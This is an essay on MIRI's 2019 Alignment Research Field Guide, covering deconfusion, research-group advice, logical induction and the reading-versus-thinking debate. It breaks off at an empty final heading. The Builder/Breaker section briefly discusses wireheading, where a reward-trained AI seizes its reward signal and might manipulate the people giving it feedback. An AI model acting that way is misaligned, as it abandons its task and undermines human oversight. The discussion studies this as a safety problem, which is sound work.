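# MIRI's Alignment Research Field Guide (2019)

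## What the guide is and why MIRI wrote it

The *Alignment Research Field Guide* is a short manual for people who want to do original research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published it in March 2019. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, posted it on the discussion site LessWrong on 8 March, according to the site's listing, and MIRI (2019) announced it the next day. Although the post carries Demski's name, the guide credits "the MIRI team" at the top and ends with the MIRI research team's signature.

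MIRI wrote the guide mainly for groups in MIRIx, a programme that helps cover the basic expenses of outside groups working on open problems in AI safety. In the announcement, MIRI mentioned a new group in Irvine, California, one restarting in Seattle and one in Vancouver that was looking for people. The guide gives advice on choosing a question, holding meetings and admitting members, which MIRI said came from its experience of what makes research groups succeed or fail. MIRI published no record of that experience, such as a count of groups or an account of one that collapsed. It called its models of group dynamics "half-baked" and asked readers to treat them as "true in spirit but false in detail", a fair description of the evidence behind most of the guide.

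MIRI is old for an AI safety organisation. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in 2013. Yudkowsky at first expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality, but he came to think this was completely wrong. MIRI says it turned to the alignment problem in about 2003.

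From 2013 MIRI's main research was in agent foundations, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defines as the attempt to give rigorous form to concepts that are still fuzzy, such as intelligence, agency and optimization. Much of the work is on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, smaller than it, and able to reason about themselves. A program that plays Go is not on the board, so it can consider each move from outside, which an embedded agent cannot do with its own actions. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares gives an example in which the whole universe is a deterministic computer program and the agent is one of its subroutines. The obvious way to choose an action is to work out what would happen after each one and take the best. But this subroutine will return exactly one action, and nobody has a satisfactory account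 of what it means to ask what would happen if it returned a different one, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

Fields in this condition are often called pre-paradigmatic, meaning they have no agreed concepts, methods or standards of progress. A chemistry professor can give a student a problem and say roughly what a solution would look like, but in agent foundations much of the work is finding out what the problem is. A guide that didn't teach newcomers how to do this would teach them very little.

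### Deconfusion

MIRI called this kind of work deconfusion. In its November 2018 strategy update, which several staff members wrote and Nate Soares signed, Soares defined deconfusion as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example is infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Georg Cantor cleared this up in the nineteenth century by defining "the same size": two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If eight new items are added to the front of the list 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, the longer list still pairs off with the original. The new items pair with 0 through 7, and each old number pairs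 with the number eight higher. So 8 plus infinity is infinity. Subtraction doesn't work the same way. Removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, removing only those from 8 upward leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. Because "infinity minus infinity" has no single value, infinity can't be subtracted from both sides.

Soares adds that at twenty he was no Cantor, yet he could think coherently about infinity because other people had passed the concepts on to him. He gives a similar example from electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday left hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and James Clerk Maxwell expressed their content in three lines. MIRI hoped to do the same for words like "optimization" and "aiming", which Soares admits he still had to explain carefully to avoid talking nonsense.

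The field guide teaches deconfusion throughout, though it never uses the word. MIRI tells readers to list what they feel confused about, to look for the simplest cases that still confuse them, and to rework their claims until each is definitely true or false. A child who wrote down "8 plus infinity is infinity, so subtract infinity from both sides" and then tried to find the wrong step would be following the procedure well.

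People disagree about whether deconfusion helps to align AI systems. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, set out the arguments about MIRI's programme, which they call "highly reliable agent designs". The deconfusion case is that people who understand agency better will be better at avoiding, detecting and fixing safety problems, and that without such understanding they have no hope. Yudkowsky compares working without it to launching a rocket at the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. Two more ambitious cases require a theory precise enough either to build at least one safe agent or to predict the behaviour of any agent. A modest one claims only that the research has some value. Richard Ngo has countered that safety work on machine learning also makes people less confused. Rohin Shah argues that an imprecise theory is too weak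 to support the long chain of inference from theory to working system, and he expects MIRI's theories to stay imprecise. Daniel Dewey objected in 2017, when he was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of MIRI. He said that the closest existing models for such a theory, idealised accounts of a perfect reasoner such as AIXI and Solomonoff induction, do not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Wei Dai has worried that success might speed up AI capabilities and so do harm.

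Dewey's objection seems the most serious, because it appeals to a track record. The following year, MIRI agreed that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, its theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but denied that this mattered. Soares wrote in his update that they were not supposed to use it, and that the gain was having such a theory at all, since nobody could write one down a few years earlier. That is a real gain, but it is hard for outsiders to check, and Soares conceded that for the time being the case for it rested mostly on abstract argument. A local group that adopts this way of working will face the same difficulty.

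### What should all readers like you do?

Before giving any advice on research, MIRI offers two arguments for taking part. The first draws on decision theory. MIRI had spent years developing theories in which an agent chooses as if it were choosing for everything that reasons as it does. MIRI points out that dozens or hundreds of similar people are reading the same document and will reason in similar ways. Each reader should therefore ask which policy would do the most good if all of them followed it, and then what someone with their particular characteristics should do under that policy.

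MIRI gives no worked example, so this one uses invented numbers. There are 100 such readers and room for 10 useful groups. Each useful group is worth 10 units, and each attempt to start one takes 1 unit from its founder, whether or not it succeeds. Twelve of the readers happen to have a partner and a room to meet in.

| Policy | Groups started | Useful groups | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
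| Everyone starts one | 100 | 10 at most | 0 at most |
| Nobody does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start one if you have a partner and a room | 12 | 10 | 88 |
| Start one with a probability of 10% | 10 on average | about 8.8 | about 78 |

"Everyone starts one" does no better than staying at home, and in practice it would do worse, since 100 founders leave nobody to join. The conditional policy does very well, but the lottery in the last row does nearly as well even though it ignores who is suited to the task. So most of the gain comes from readers not all doing the same thing. Dividing them by whether they have a partner and a room is a good choice because both also affect whether a group will work.

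The result depends on how many people meet the condition. If 60 readers have a partner and a room, the same policy yields 40. If only 3 do, it yields 27. Actual readers don't know how many people meet the condition or how many useful groups the field has room for, and MIRI doesn't estimate either number. It is also unclear how many of the 100 reason alike. Someone who starts a group because a friend suggested it isn't following anybody's policy, and we can infer little about what that person will do from a reader's choice.

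The practical advice is useful despite these doubts. A reader who rejects the decision theory, and asks only whether one more group in their town would be useful, will still want to know whether a partner and a place to meet are available and whether a group already exists. The argument also discourages people from assuming that somebody else will start a group, and from starting something out of guilt, which MIRI explicitly mentions as a cause of wrong choices. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Alignment Research Field Guide* liked the introduction but found it an odd match for what follows, which is sensible advice for starting almost any research group. That seems right, since very little of the later advice depends on the introduction.

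### The iron cube

MIRI's other argument is an analogy with lifting a heavy object. A solid iron cube one metre on a side weighs about 16,000 pounds. If each person can lift about 100 pounds, some 150 people should be able to move it, but only about 10 fit around the cube, and together they can lift only 1,000 pounds. By this analogy, alignment lacks room for more people to work on it at once. MIRI presents MIRIx groups as one of the best ways to increase the "surface area" of people working on the problem, and says that it does not want to become the bottleneck or the authority on how to think about it.

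The cube analogy is a better argument for independent questions than for more groups, because inviting more friends does not give the cube more surface area. More people can get a grip only if somebody brings ropes or cuts the cube up. Likewise, a new group helps only if it finds a part of the problem that nobody is working on yet, and going over MIRI's existing questions in MIRI's existing terms does not achieve that. MIRI seems to recognize this, since it asks for a field of explorers and tells readers to look for their own questions.

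The guide is also hard to reconcile with what MIRI had published less than four months earlier. In the 2018 update, Soares wrote that naming the alignment problem precisely was probably a serial challenge, in which some confusions can't be resolved until others have been. He added that such progress regularly comes from relatively small communities. If the work has to be done in sequence, it is unclear why more researchers would help.

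They can help with each step. If one group has a 10% chance each year of making the next step (again, an invented number), it will wait ten years on average. If ten such groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 65%, and the average wait falls to about a year and a half. Small communities are not a problem either, because ten groups of four people are ten small communities. But this calculation holds only if the groups try different things and whoever succeeds tells the others. If the successful group doesn't share its result, the next step has to wait until each group has repeated the last one.

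MIRI was moving away from the second condition. In the same update, it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. Insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which ones would. Researchers also reported thinking more freely in private. Soares acknowledged the drawbacks: less outside feedback, slower progress for other researchers, and more difficulty attracting and evaluating new people. He also granted that the longer a result stays private, the more likely someone else is to waste effort rediscovering it.

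So in the winter of 2018–19 MIRI was telling outsiders that it did not want to be the bottleneck while keeping most of its own new results from them. The two positions can be partly reconciled. "Embedded Agency", Demski and Scott Garrabrant's introduction to the agent foundations work, was public, and MIRI's newsletter promoted it alongside the guide, so outside groups had plenty to start from. A guide that helps strangers become researchers might also make up for some of the recruiting MIRI lost through secrecy, although MIRI did not give this as a reason. Still, a MIRIx group in 2019 could not know whether MIRI had already done the same work in private. The cube argument needs groups to explore different areas, and they cannot do so reliably without knowing what the others are working on.

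### The guide since 2019

Readers liked the guide. A LessWrong curator selected it for promotion, citing its value to anyone setting up a local research group, and a later reviewer in the comments on the *Alignment Research Field Guide* called it better than anything else of its kind. It has 266 points on the site. It did less well in LessWrong's retrospective vote on the posts of 2019, in which 88 people assessed 116 posts. The *2019 Review* lists the 15 posts that the site's more established users ranked highest, which include two other posts by Demski but not the guide. LessWrong still included it in *The Engines of Cognition*, a four-volume set of more than 50 of that year's best essays. The computer scientist Gasarch (2022), in *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, recommended the set but complained that its writers on AI talk at length about ideas they should try. None of these judgements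 measures what happens to groups that follow the guide.

MIRI continued to recommend the guide. Its older research page is largely a reading list of textbooks and papers, and in March 2019 MIRI added a note there directing programmers to its workshops and people curious about its research problems to "Embedded Agency" and the field guide. In a second note, from June 2022, MIRI said that hiring had slowed and the workshops were not running. On the same page, MIRI now advises would-be contributors to start with the field guide, an essay called "How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency", and a set of conversations it published in late 2021.

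By then MIRI's own research had changed course more than once. MIRI describes 2017 to 2020 as a period of engineering-heavy work, followed by several years of reorienting. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, published that September, reports that MIRI had moved away from agent foundations because it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about significant results arriving in time. The shift shows in MIRI's publication list, as copied by Longterm Wiki, which has Garrabrant's mathematical papers on agents and time under 2021 and, under 2024, a report on international agreements about AI development and a paper on what effective regulation needs from AI evaluations. MIRI opened its March 2026 newsletter, also preserved by Longterm Wiki, by urging readers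 to buy tickets for a documentary about AI. Newcomers who follow MIRI's 2019 advice to go on from the field guide to "Embedded Agency" are now taking up research that MIRI has largely left.

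## Choosing a question and making it precise

MIRI's guide gives newcomers four steps for finding their own questions. They first list things they don't know how to do or feel confused about. The list can also include half-developed ideas. The guide tells anyone who can't think of a question to say "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem" and start explaining the solution in detail. They will soon get stuck, and that gives them a question. Next they pick whatever on the list interests them most, even if something else seems more important.

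Then they write down everything they think they know about it and everything they think they don't, without worrying yet about whether the claims are true or the questions make sense. Next, they rework each claim until it is definitely true or false. Finally, they keep repeating the process with smaller questions and more rigour, looking for the simplest case that still confuses them. MIRI warns against "dutiful completeness" and welcomes sidetracks, even into mathematics that isn't obviously relevant, because they build ability and sometimes turn out to matter. No sidetrack could count as evidence against this advice, since even an irrelevant one can be said to have built ability. The guide also recommends writing up any mathematical result or well-posed mathematical question, partly because writing improves the writer's understanding.

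People ask MIRI how anyone can do real research in an afternoon when even a summer internship feels too short. MIRI answers that if you can't make progress in five minutes, you can't make it in a million years either. This shows only that some five-minute stretches must be productive; most of the others could still go on reading, waiting and mistakes. MIRI makes a better point about how to measure progress, which is that an afternoon can change what one person understands even though it rarely produces anything outsiders would count.

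### A digit of pi

The guide has no worked example of the four steps, so the one here is a reconstruction. Its mathematics comes from papers by MIRI researchers and their co-authors, who may have reached it quite differently.

Suppose a newcomer lists three questions. How much more likely did the twin prime conjecture become when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes? How sure can anyone be of a program's output before running it? What is the probability that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7? The newcomer picks the digit of pi, because it looks so easy, and writes down:

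- There are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them, so the probability is 1/10.
- The digit is already settled. It is 7 or it isn't, and chance has nothing to do with it.
- If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
- Somebody who knew the digit could take money from anyone who bet at 1/10.

These are incompatible. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*, using an earlier digit. If the digit is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7", because in standard logic anything implies a true statement. "The digit is 7" must therefore be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If the digit is not 7, the same reasoning gives "the digit is not 7" probability 1, so "the digit is 7" has probability 0. Either way, 1/10 is wrong. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) note in *Inductive Coherence* that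 the same is true of programs, since probabilities that obey the usual rules must give probability 1 to the output of every computation that eventually stops.

I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950. A newcomer who gets this far in an afternoon has learned something, but still has more than seventy years of later work to catch up on.

The obvious fix is to respect only implications that somebody has already proved. This permits 1/10, but it also permits 1/2 and 99/100. We can't explain why 1/10 is better by looking at a single digit, because once somebody computes it, the best answer will turn out to have been 0 or 1. It helps to consider an endless list of claims instead, such as "the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7" for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and to require that the probabilities approach the fraction of claims that are true.

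That still isn't right. Half of the claims "1 is even", "2 is even", "3 is even" and so on are true, but someone who answers 1/2 every time has missed the pattern. The overall fraction is a good answer only when no quick method can pick out claims that are true more often than the rest. The reasoner also needs a time limit, or it could just compute the digits. The question now has a yes-or-no answer. It asks whether some algorithm, working within a time limit, can take any list of claims whose truth looks to every quick test like flips of a biased coin, and give probabilities that approach the coin's bias.

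### What the papers proved

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar, Demski and colleagues, 2015) showed that the answer is yes. Its example uses the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on. With one arrow the number is 3^3, or 27. With two it is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is a tower of that many 3s, and nobody is ever likely to know its first digit. All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which says that the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A sensible quick estimate of the probability that one of these numbers starts with a 1 is therefore log₁₀ 2, or about 30%. An algorithm passes the Benford test if the probabilities it assigns to these numbers starting with a 1 approach that value.

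A program that always prints 0.30103 passes. The authors saw this and set a harder test, in which one algorithm must find the right probability for every "irreducible pattern". Take a list of claims, all provable or disprovable, and let any quick program of k bits select some of them. The list is an irreducible pattern with probability p if, among the first m claims selected, the true fraction r always satisfies

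|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. Real coin flips almost surely stay within a bound of this kind. Longer programs get more leeway, since there are more of them and some will hit on accidental patterns.

To assign a probability to a claim, the algorithm tests many candidates. It checks each candidate P against every short program Y that picks out a collection containing the claim. For each Y, it looks for a simple collection X, also containing the claim, such that about a fraction P of the settled claims in both X and Y are true. A candidate gets a high penalty if, for some Y, every X is either complicated or a bad fit. The algorithm returns the candidate whose worst penalty is lowest. For distant digits of pi, X could be "claims that a distant digit is a 7", and 1/10 avoids a high penalty unless some Y finds a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this algorithm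 passes the harder test. They left open whether an algorithm could also settle on logically consistent probabilities for all claims, including those that can't be proved or disproved.

*Logical Induction* achieved both the following year, under somewhat different definitions. The paper treats each claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. New theorems come out each day. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

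Suppose the price of "this distant digit is a 7" stays at 15 cents. A trader who sells one share in each of 1,000 such claims takes in $150 and eventually pays out about $100. If the price stays at 5 cents, buying the shares also earns about $50. Since the trader can repeat this forever, the price has to approach 10 cents, where nobody can profit without finding a pattern in the digits.

This also deals with the last item on the newcomer's list. In Bruno de Finetti's classic defence of the rules of probability, a reasoner is irrational if a bookmaker can be certain of winning money from them. A bookmaker who knows one more mathematical fact than the reasoner can always do this. Garrabrant and colleagues count only bookmakers who can work out their bets efficiently, so it is no longer irrational to be unsure of a digit that nobody can compute in time.

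Formally, let φ₁, φ₂, … be decidable claims that an efficient program can write down, and let ℙₙ(φₙ) be the price of φₙ on day n. If no selection rule computed efficiently from the prices finds a subset with a long-run frequency of truth other than p, then ℙₙ(φₙ) − p goes to 0. To get 10% for pi, one has to assume that its distant digits have no pattern such a rule could find. Even then, the theorem guarantees nothing about any single digit. "Logical Induction" also proves that a logical inductor remains one if someone replaces its prices for a day, for instance by setting them all to zero on day 23. So the newcomer's original question has no proved answer, though there is a good account of why 10% is the right policy for questions like it. The paper calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

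One part of the paper does look like MIRI's third step. It wasn't clear what would count as a solution, so the researchers collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner, looked for connections and conflicts among them, and found that some were incompatible. They designed their algorithm to have just two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow.

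### Starting from a plan

The pi example makes MIRI's method look better than it is, because it starts from a question already known to be fruitful. A newcomer who follows curiosity can't be sure of that. In the comments on MIRI's guide, one reviewer objected to this part of the advice, arguing that there are ways to check how promising an idea is for alignment. The reviewer thought full-time researchers working alone would get the most from the guide's model of conversation, and those who want to build a team from its advice on logistics. But the reviewer thought encouraging curiosity made sense for aspiring researchers, the audience for the four steps, because many of them feel obliged to understand everything before they play with a question.

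Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) describes one such check, a game taken from a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The Builder proposes a plan for avoiding catastrophe, and the Breaker looks for ways it could fail. They are on the same side. The Breaker is mainly responsible for keeping them from accepting a bad plan, while the Builder tries to keep them from rejecting a good one.

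The goal is a plan that is robust in Demski's sense, meaning that it comes with an argument that leads by sound reasoning from explicit assumptions to a meaningful guarantee of safety. The assumptions should be as few and as plausible as possible. Their number matters a lot because if a plan needs five independent assumptions, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 59%.

The Breaker can attack an assumption with a plausible counterexample, or describe a case in which every assumption holds and things still go badly. The Builder then fills in the argument or adds an assumption. An assumption can survive a counterexample that is improbable enough. If the Builder assumes that at least one of ten coins will land heads, the Breaker can point out that all ten will land tails about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often when the stakes are this high. With a billion coins,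 all tails is so unlikely that the Breaker has no reason to raise it.

Demski's main example is wireheading, in which an AI system trained by reward takes control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. Demski says researchers needn't confidently predict wireheading to treat it as a problem. A system whose goal is to do the task and one whose goal is high reward can behave identically in training, so the rewards alone can't rule out the second kind. That possibility is enough to break a plan that assumes systems won't wirehead. A plan that relied on wireheading would be just as fragile, since the Breaker could ask what happens if the system doesn't. One proposed remedy is to let people give feedback on hypothetical situations, including ones where the system tampers with its reward. Demski thinks this helps, but the game continues because the system might then try to manipulate the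 people judging the hypotheticals.

After a few rounds, the players notice that they keep needing the same vague words, such as "agent", "values", "beliefs" and "optimization", and these are the words to deconfuse. Demski suggests playing until there is a vague but plausible plan in plain English, then asking which terms need a stricter definition before anyone can judge the plan. This could lead to the pi question. For example, if a plan requires a system to predict what a program will do before running it, someone has to define what it means to have reasonable beliefs about an unfinished computation.

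In the comments, Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected that the game leads people to keep assuming speculative dangers until they end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Turner's example was a network that first learns from ordinary data and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. Turner conjectured that the network would not yet have a detailed model of its own training, so the early rewards would lead it to value diamonds instead of the reward process. That might be wrong, but researchers could test it experimentally. Turner complained that people hear the Breaker's objection, decide that basic reinforcement learning won't work, and start designing something very complicated.

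Demski replied that the Builder is free to make this argument or to test the assumption. The game is a kind of search, and players who get stuck should return to plans they had put aside. If they treat every counterexample as decisive, they are playing badly. But Demski also admitted to a bias against experiments, saying it is hard to generalise confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones. Turner accepted that the criticism applied to the game as Turner remembered people playing it, not to the ideal version.

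Demski is right about the rules, but Turner's worry should still concern a small group of beginners. Thinking of a way for a plan to fail is much easier than thinking of a plan, so the Breaker will usually win. A simple precaution is to write down which assumption led the group to reject each plan and what evidence would make the plan worth reconsidering.

This is in some tension with the guide Demski posted in 2019, in which MIRI warned readers against trying to work out "top-down what the field as a whole needs". By 2022 Demski was recommending that people play the game on the whole alignment problem for a while before settling on one part, but still thought it fine to pursue a concept because it "just seems somehow important". The two pieces of advice work best at different times. Someone who can't start should follow their curiosity, but after three months on a question they should be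 able to name a plan that needs the answer.

### Formalizing too early

In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021) defines deconfusion as explaining a confusing idea in terms of better-understood ones "with an application in mind". The researcher uses the application to decide which version of the idea to look for.

Later that summer, Shimi warned against moving to mathematics too quickly. Researchers with a mathematical background feel that talking isn't real work the way equations are, so they rush to a definition and then study it instead of the idea. Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science, had done this with "goal-directedness", and had even argued that one could clarify the concept without paying much attention to its applications. Shimi later decided that this was a mistake. According to Shimi, Scott Garrabrant keeps ideas vague until they settle into their final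 form. Shimi also recommends imagining that the definition is wrong and looking for where it failed, or building several simple models that contradict one another. Philosophers may need the opposite advice, since many of them formalize too little.

MIRI's instruction to rework claims until they are definitely true or false needs a qualification, because a precise claim can still be about the wrong thing. For example, "This program passes the Benford test" is definitely true of the program that only prints 0.30103, but we learn nothing about good reasoning from it.

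It is also hard to tell whether the work is making progress. MIRI tells readers to follow their own taste, which helps people who are afraid to start but gives them no reason to stop. Shimi proposes asking whether a definition fits the original intuitions and whether it helps with the application, and concludes that deconfusion is easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research. That is too optimistic, because Shimi counts curiosity as an application, and a definition that only has to satisfy its author's curiosity will probably pass.

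Shimi's list of the symptoms of confusion makes a better test. One symptom is a disagreement in which neither side can identify the underlying point of dispute. Two people can write down what they disagree about before they start and again a month later. If they still can't name a case on which they would give different answers, they haven't made much progress, even if they enjoyed the work. Recognition from other researchers is stronger evidence of progress, but it comes too late to guide the work. For example, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, eight years after the result appeared.

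### When AI systems can do the proofs

In 2019, a group that had made its question precise still had to find the proof, which has since become much easier. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name, released in 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-open problems.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues point out that most work on translating mathematics into machine-checkable form deals with single statements, but real projects need interconnected axioms, definitions and lemmas before anyone can state the target theorem. In the pi example, most of the difficulty was in finding the right definitions of "looks random" and "exploit".

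The evidence that models can supply new ideas of this sort is weaker. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. This was a single comparison in machine learning, not alignment theory. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a broader test. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

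Getting proofs quickly from a model also makes it more tempting to formalize too early, since a group can now have a correct proof about a bad definition in an afternoon. The group would do better to give the model the Breaker's role and ask it for the most trivial program that satisfies the definition. For the original Benford test, that program prints 0.30103.

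## Whether to think first or read first

Anyone who follows the guide's four steps will soon have a question that other people have written about, or one close to it. The guide's most disputed advice is about when to read that work. MIRI tells readers to concentrate on their own understanding and go back to papers and proofs as often as their questions require, rather than think of research as "study, then contribute". It finds nothing inherently wrong with reading papers, even just to get an overview of the field, but it wants groups to spend fewer than half their meetings on existing material.

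One of MIRI's reasons is that reading easily becomes the goal. People who study now to contribute later tend to collect information, when they should be looking for what they need in order to understand something. Reading also has no obvious stopping point, because there is always more to learn and nobody can tell in advance how much background is enough. Some people hesitate forever, and others lean on established researchers, as if those researchers knew exactly what a newcomer needs to learn. MIRI recommends "throwing out the whole question of authority". It advises readers to write down their first five ideas, even if they are sure all five are wrong, then try to make them work and see what fails. MIRI also wants "a field full of explorers", not a hundred bright people who ask the same questions and share the same assumptions.

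The worry about endless preparation is reasonable, but it only counts against reading without a limit. Someone who reads three papers over a weekend and starts work on Monday has avoided the problem. The argument about explorers also counts against limited reading, since even three papers could give everyone the same assumptions. But people can share assumptions without reading anything. If MIRI's readers think as much alike as its argument from decision theory requires, a hundred of them starting from scratch will have many of the same first ideas and probably make the same first mistakes. To avoid this, they need some idea of what other people have already tried.

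### The 2019 debate

In December 2019 Kaj Sotala, who writes about multi-agent models of the mind, asked on LessWrong when it is good advice to ignore existing research. Sotala quoted the field guide and an essay by Alex Turner, who described staring at a problem alone and assuming that existing work on it was confused and unhelpful. Turner thought this reasonable in a field as young as alignment, but not in physics or abstract algebra. (In 2024 Turner added a note saying that the essay no longer described how Turner does research.)

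Sotala worried that people who invent their own physics without studying the real thing become cranks. In most fields, amateurs believe some intuitive assumption that is wrong for reasons they are unlikely to discover by themselves. Sotala wasn't satisfied with restricting the advice to young fields either, because philosophy is old and thinking for oneself seems sensible there.

One commenter replied that Richard Feynman told students to derive physics from scratch. Another answered that Feynman's advice was to learn a topic, put the book aside, and see whether you could rederive it. That checks what you learned from the book, so it doesn't support skipping the book. Jan Kulveit, who trained in theoretical physics, took some pride at school in rederiving results instead of remembering them, but said this stopped working once he reached physics from about 1940 onwards.

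The objection applies to some parts of alignment more than others. No existing experiments could show a newcomer's idea of "agency" to be wrong, so someone who puts off reading the literature on it misses little that is settled. But a few pages of reading on logical uncertainty would save a newcomer from trying to reconcile a 1/10 chance for each possible value of an uncomputed digit of pi with the usual rules of probability.

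Rohin Shah disagreed with the guide's advice in almost every case, including alignment. He agreed with MIRI that many people make a mistake by planning to learn linear algebra, probability theory, computational complexity, machine learning and deep reinforcement learning before they let themselves think about AI safety. But he thought people should have questions almost immediately, and that one of the first things to do with a question is to look for existing research on it. He argued that working from first principles takes so much time that it is almost never worthwhile.

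Shah also acknowledged what readers lose. People who work something out for themselves learn from the dead ends why things are the way they are, and they can't do this once they have read the answer. Readers may also accept a technique whose flaws they would have noticed if they had started from scratch. Shah's remedy was to learn to spot and question an argument's assumptions. Shah even granted that someone who only wanted to understand a subject as well as possible should never read about it.

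That concession brings Shah surprisingly close to MIRI, which tells readers to "optimize for your own understanding". It also seems too generous given Soares's example, since few people would understand infinity better after a lifetime of trying to do without Cantor.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed that it almost always works to think about a problem first, then read everything others have written about it, then combine the two. How long to think first depends on how fast people can realistically expect to progress and how much others have probably achieved already. Kosoy would skip this first step when people can't yet understand the question or why anyone would ask it, or when the answer depends on data they don't have. After combining the two, people should ask what the other researchers understood that they didn't, and how they could learn to do the same.

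Kulveit agreed with Kosoy and said that people in the LessWrong and AI safety community sometimes skip the reading, or give up when it is hard. Others read but combine the results badly, for instance by taking partial credit for discoveries that outsiders already know about. Kulveit thought this made the culture insular and could put off experts from elsewhere. *How do you balance reading and thinking*, an EA Forum discussion, includes a similar complaint that effective altruists tend to think hard alone, then rediscover existing ideas and give them new names.

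John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave the best examples in favour of thinking first. As a first-year student, he spent a winter break looking for an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT, a problem in computer science. He didn't find one, but he called it probably the most valuable month, hour for hour, that he had spent on understanding complexity theory, because when he later studied the standard proofs he kept recognising things he had played with. His second example came after years of building models of financial markets, when he noticed something in one of them that looked like a utility function, the economist's measure of what someone prefers. This led him to the equilibrium models of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. He had already derived most of their content, along with some pieces that weren't in the textbooks.

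These are good reasons to believe thinking first can help someone learn. They are weaker evidence that it saves time, because we don't know what Wentworth would have understood after a month with a textbook and exercises. The market models could even support Shah's view, since a week in the library might have spared Wentworth much of the work.

### How long to think

Kosoy's order is the best of these proposals, mainly because wrongly reading first is a worse mistake than wrongly thinking first. People who read a paper first can't find out what they would have thought without it, while those who think for an afternoon and then find the answer in a paper have lost only an afternoon and will probably read the paper better for it. This justifies some thinking at the start, but not much.

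Newcomers don't know how much others have achieved until they look, which makes it hard to use that to decide how long to think before reading. But they can find out how much work exists without reading it. A researcher or an AI model can tell them whether there is a literature and what people call it, without describing the ideas. The name matters because a search for one's own term may find nothing. For example, mathematicians use "Chu spaces" for what agent foundations researchers call "Cartesian frames".

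A workable rule is for a researcher to write down the question and some first thoughts, then find out roughly how much work exists. If many talented people have worked on the problem, the researcher thinks about it until they can explain why it is hard. If few have, the researcher keeps thinking until they are stuck and don't expect to get unstuck soon. Then they read, with their own notes beside them.

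Wentworth's example, 3-SAT, is a good case of an open problem that many people have worked on. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be true at once, where each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion combinations of true and false. Nobody knows whether some method can always solve the problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the list's length, which would be much faster than trying every combination.

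A beginner might start with conditions that have only two parts. Given "x or y", making x false forces y to be true, which may force something else, and following these chains solves the problem quickly. With three parts, making x false leaves "y or z", which forces neither, so the beginner has to guess again, and the guesses multiply. Someone who has noticed this has learned in an afternoon why the obvious approach fails, though not that every approach fails, and by the rule it is time to read. Someone who instead thinks they have found a fast method should read even sooner, because Kosoy warns against trusting an easy proof of something widely considered difficult.

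Suppose a group is working on an obscure new problem, such as testing whether a planning program meant to optimize only today's results also gives weight to tomorrow's, and a search turns up just two blog posts. The group can reasonably spend several weeks on its own ideas first, as long as it is still making progress. Shah would read the posts on the first day, which is hard to object to strongly, since it takes an hour and two posts can't contain many answers. A group, unlike a person working alone, can do both. One member can read the posts and say nothing about them until the others have written down their own approach, then point out what they missed.

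### What happened to people who tried

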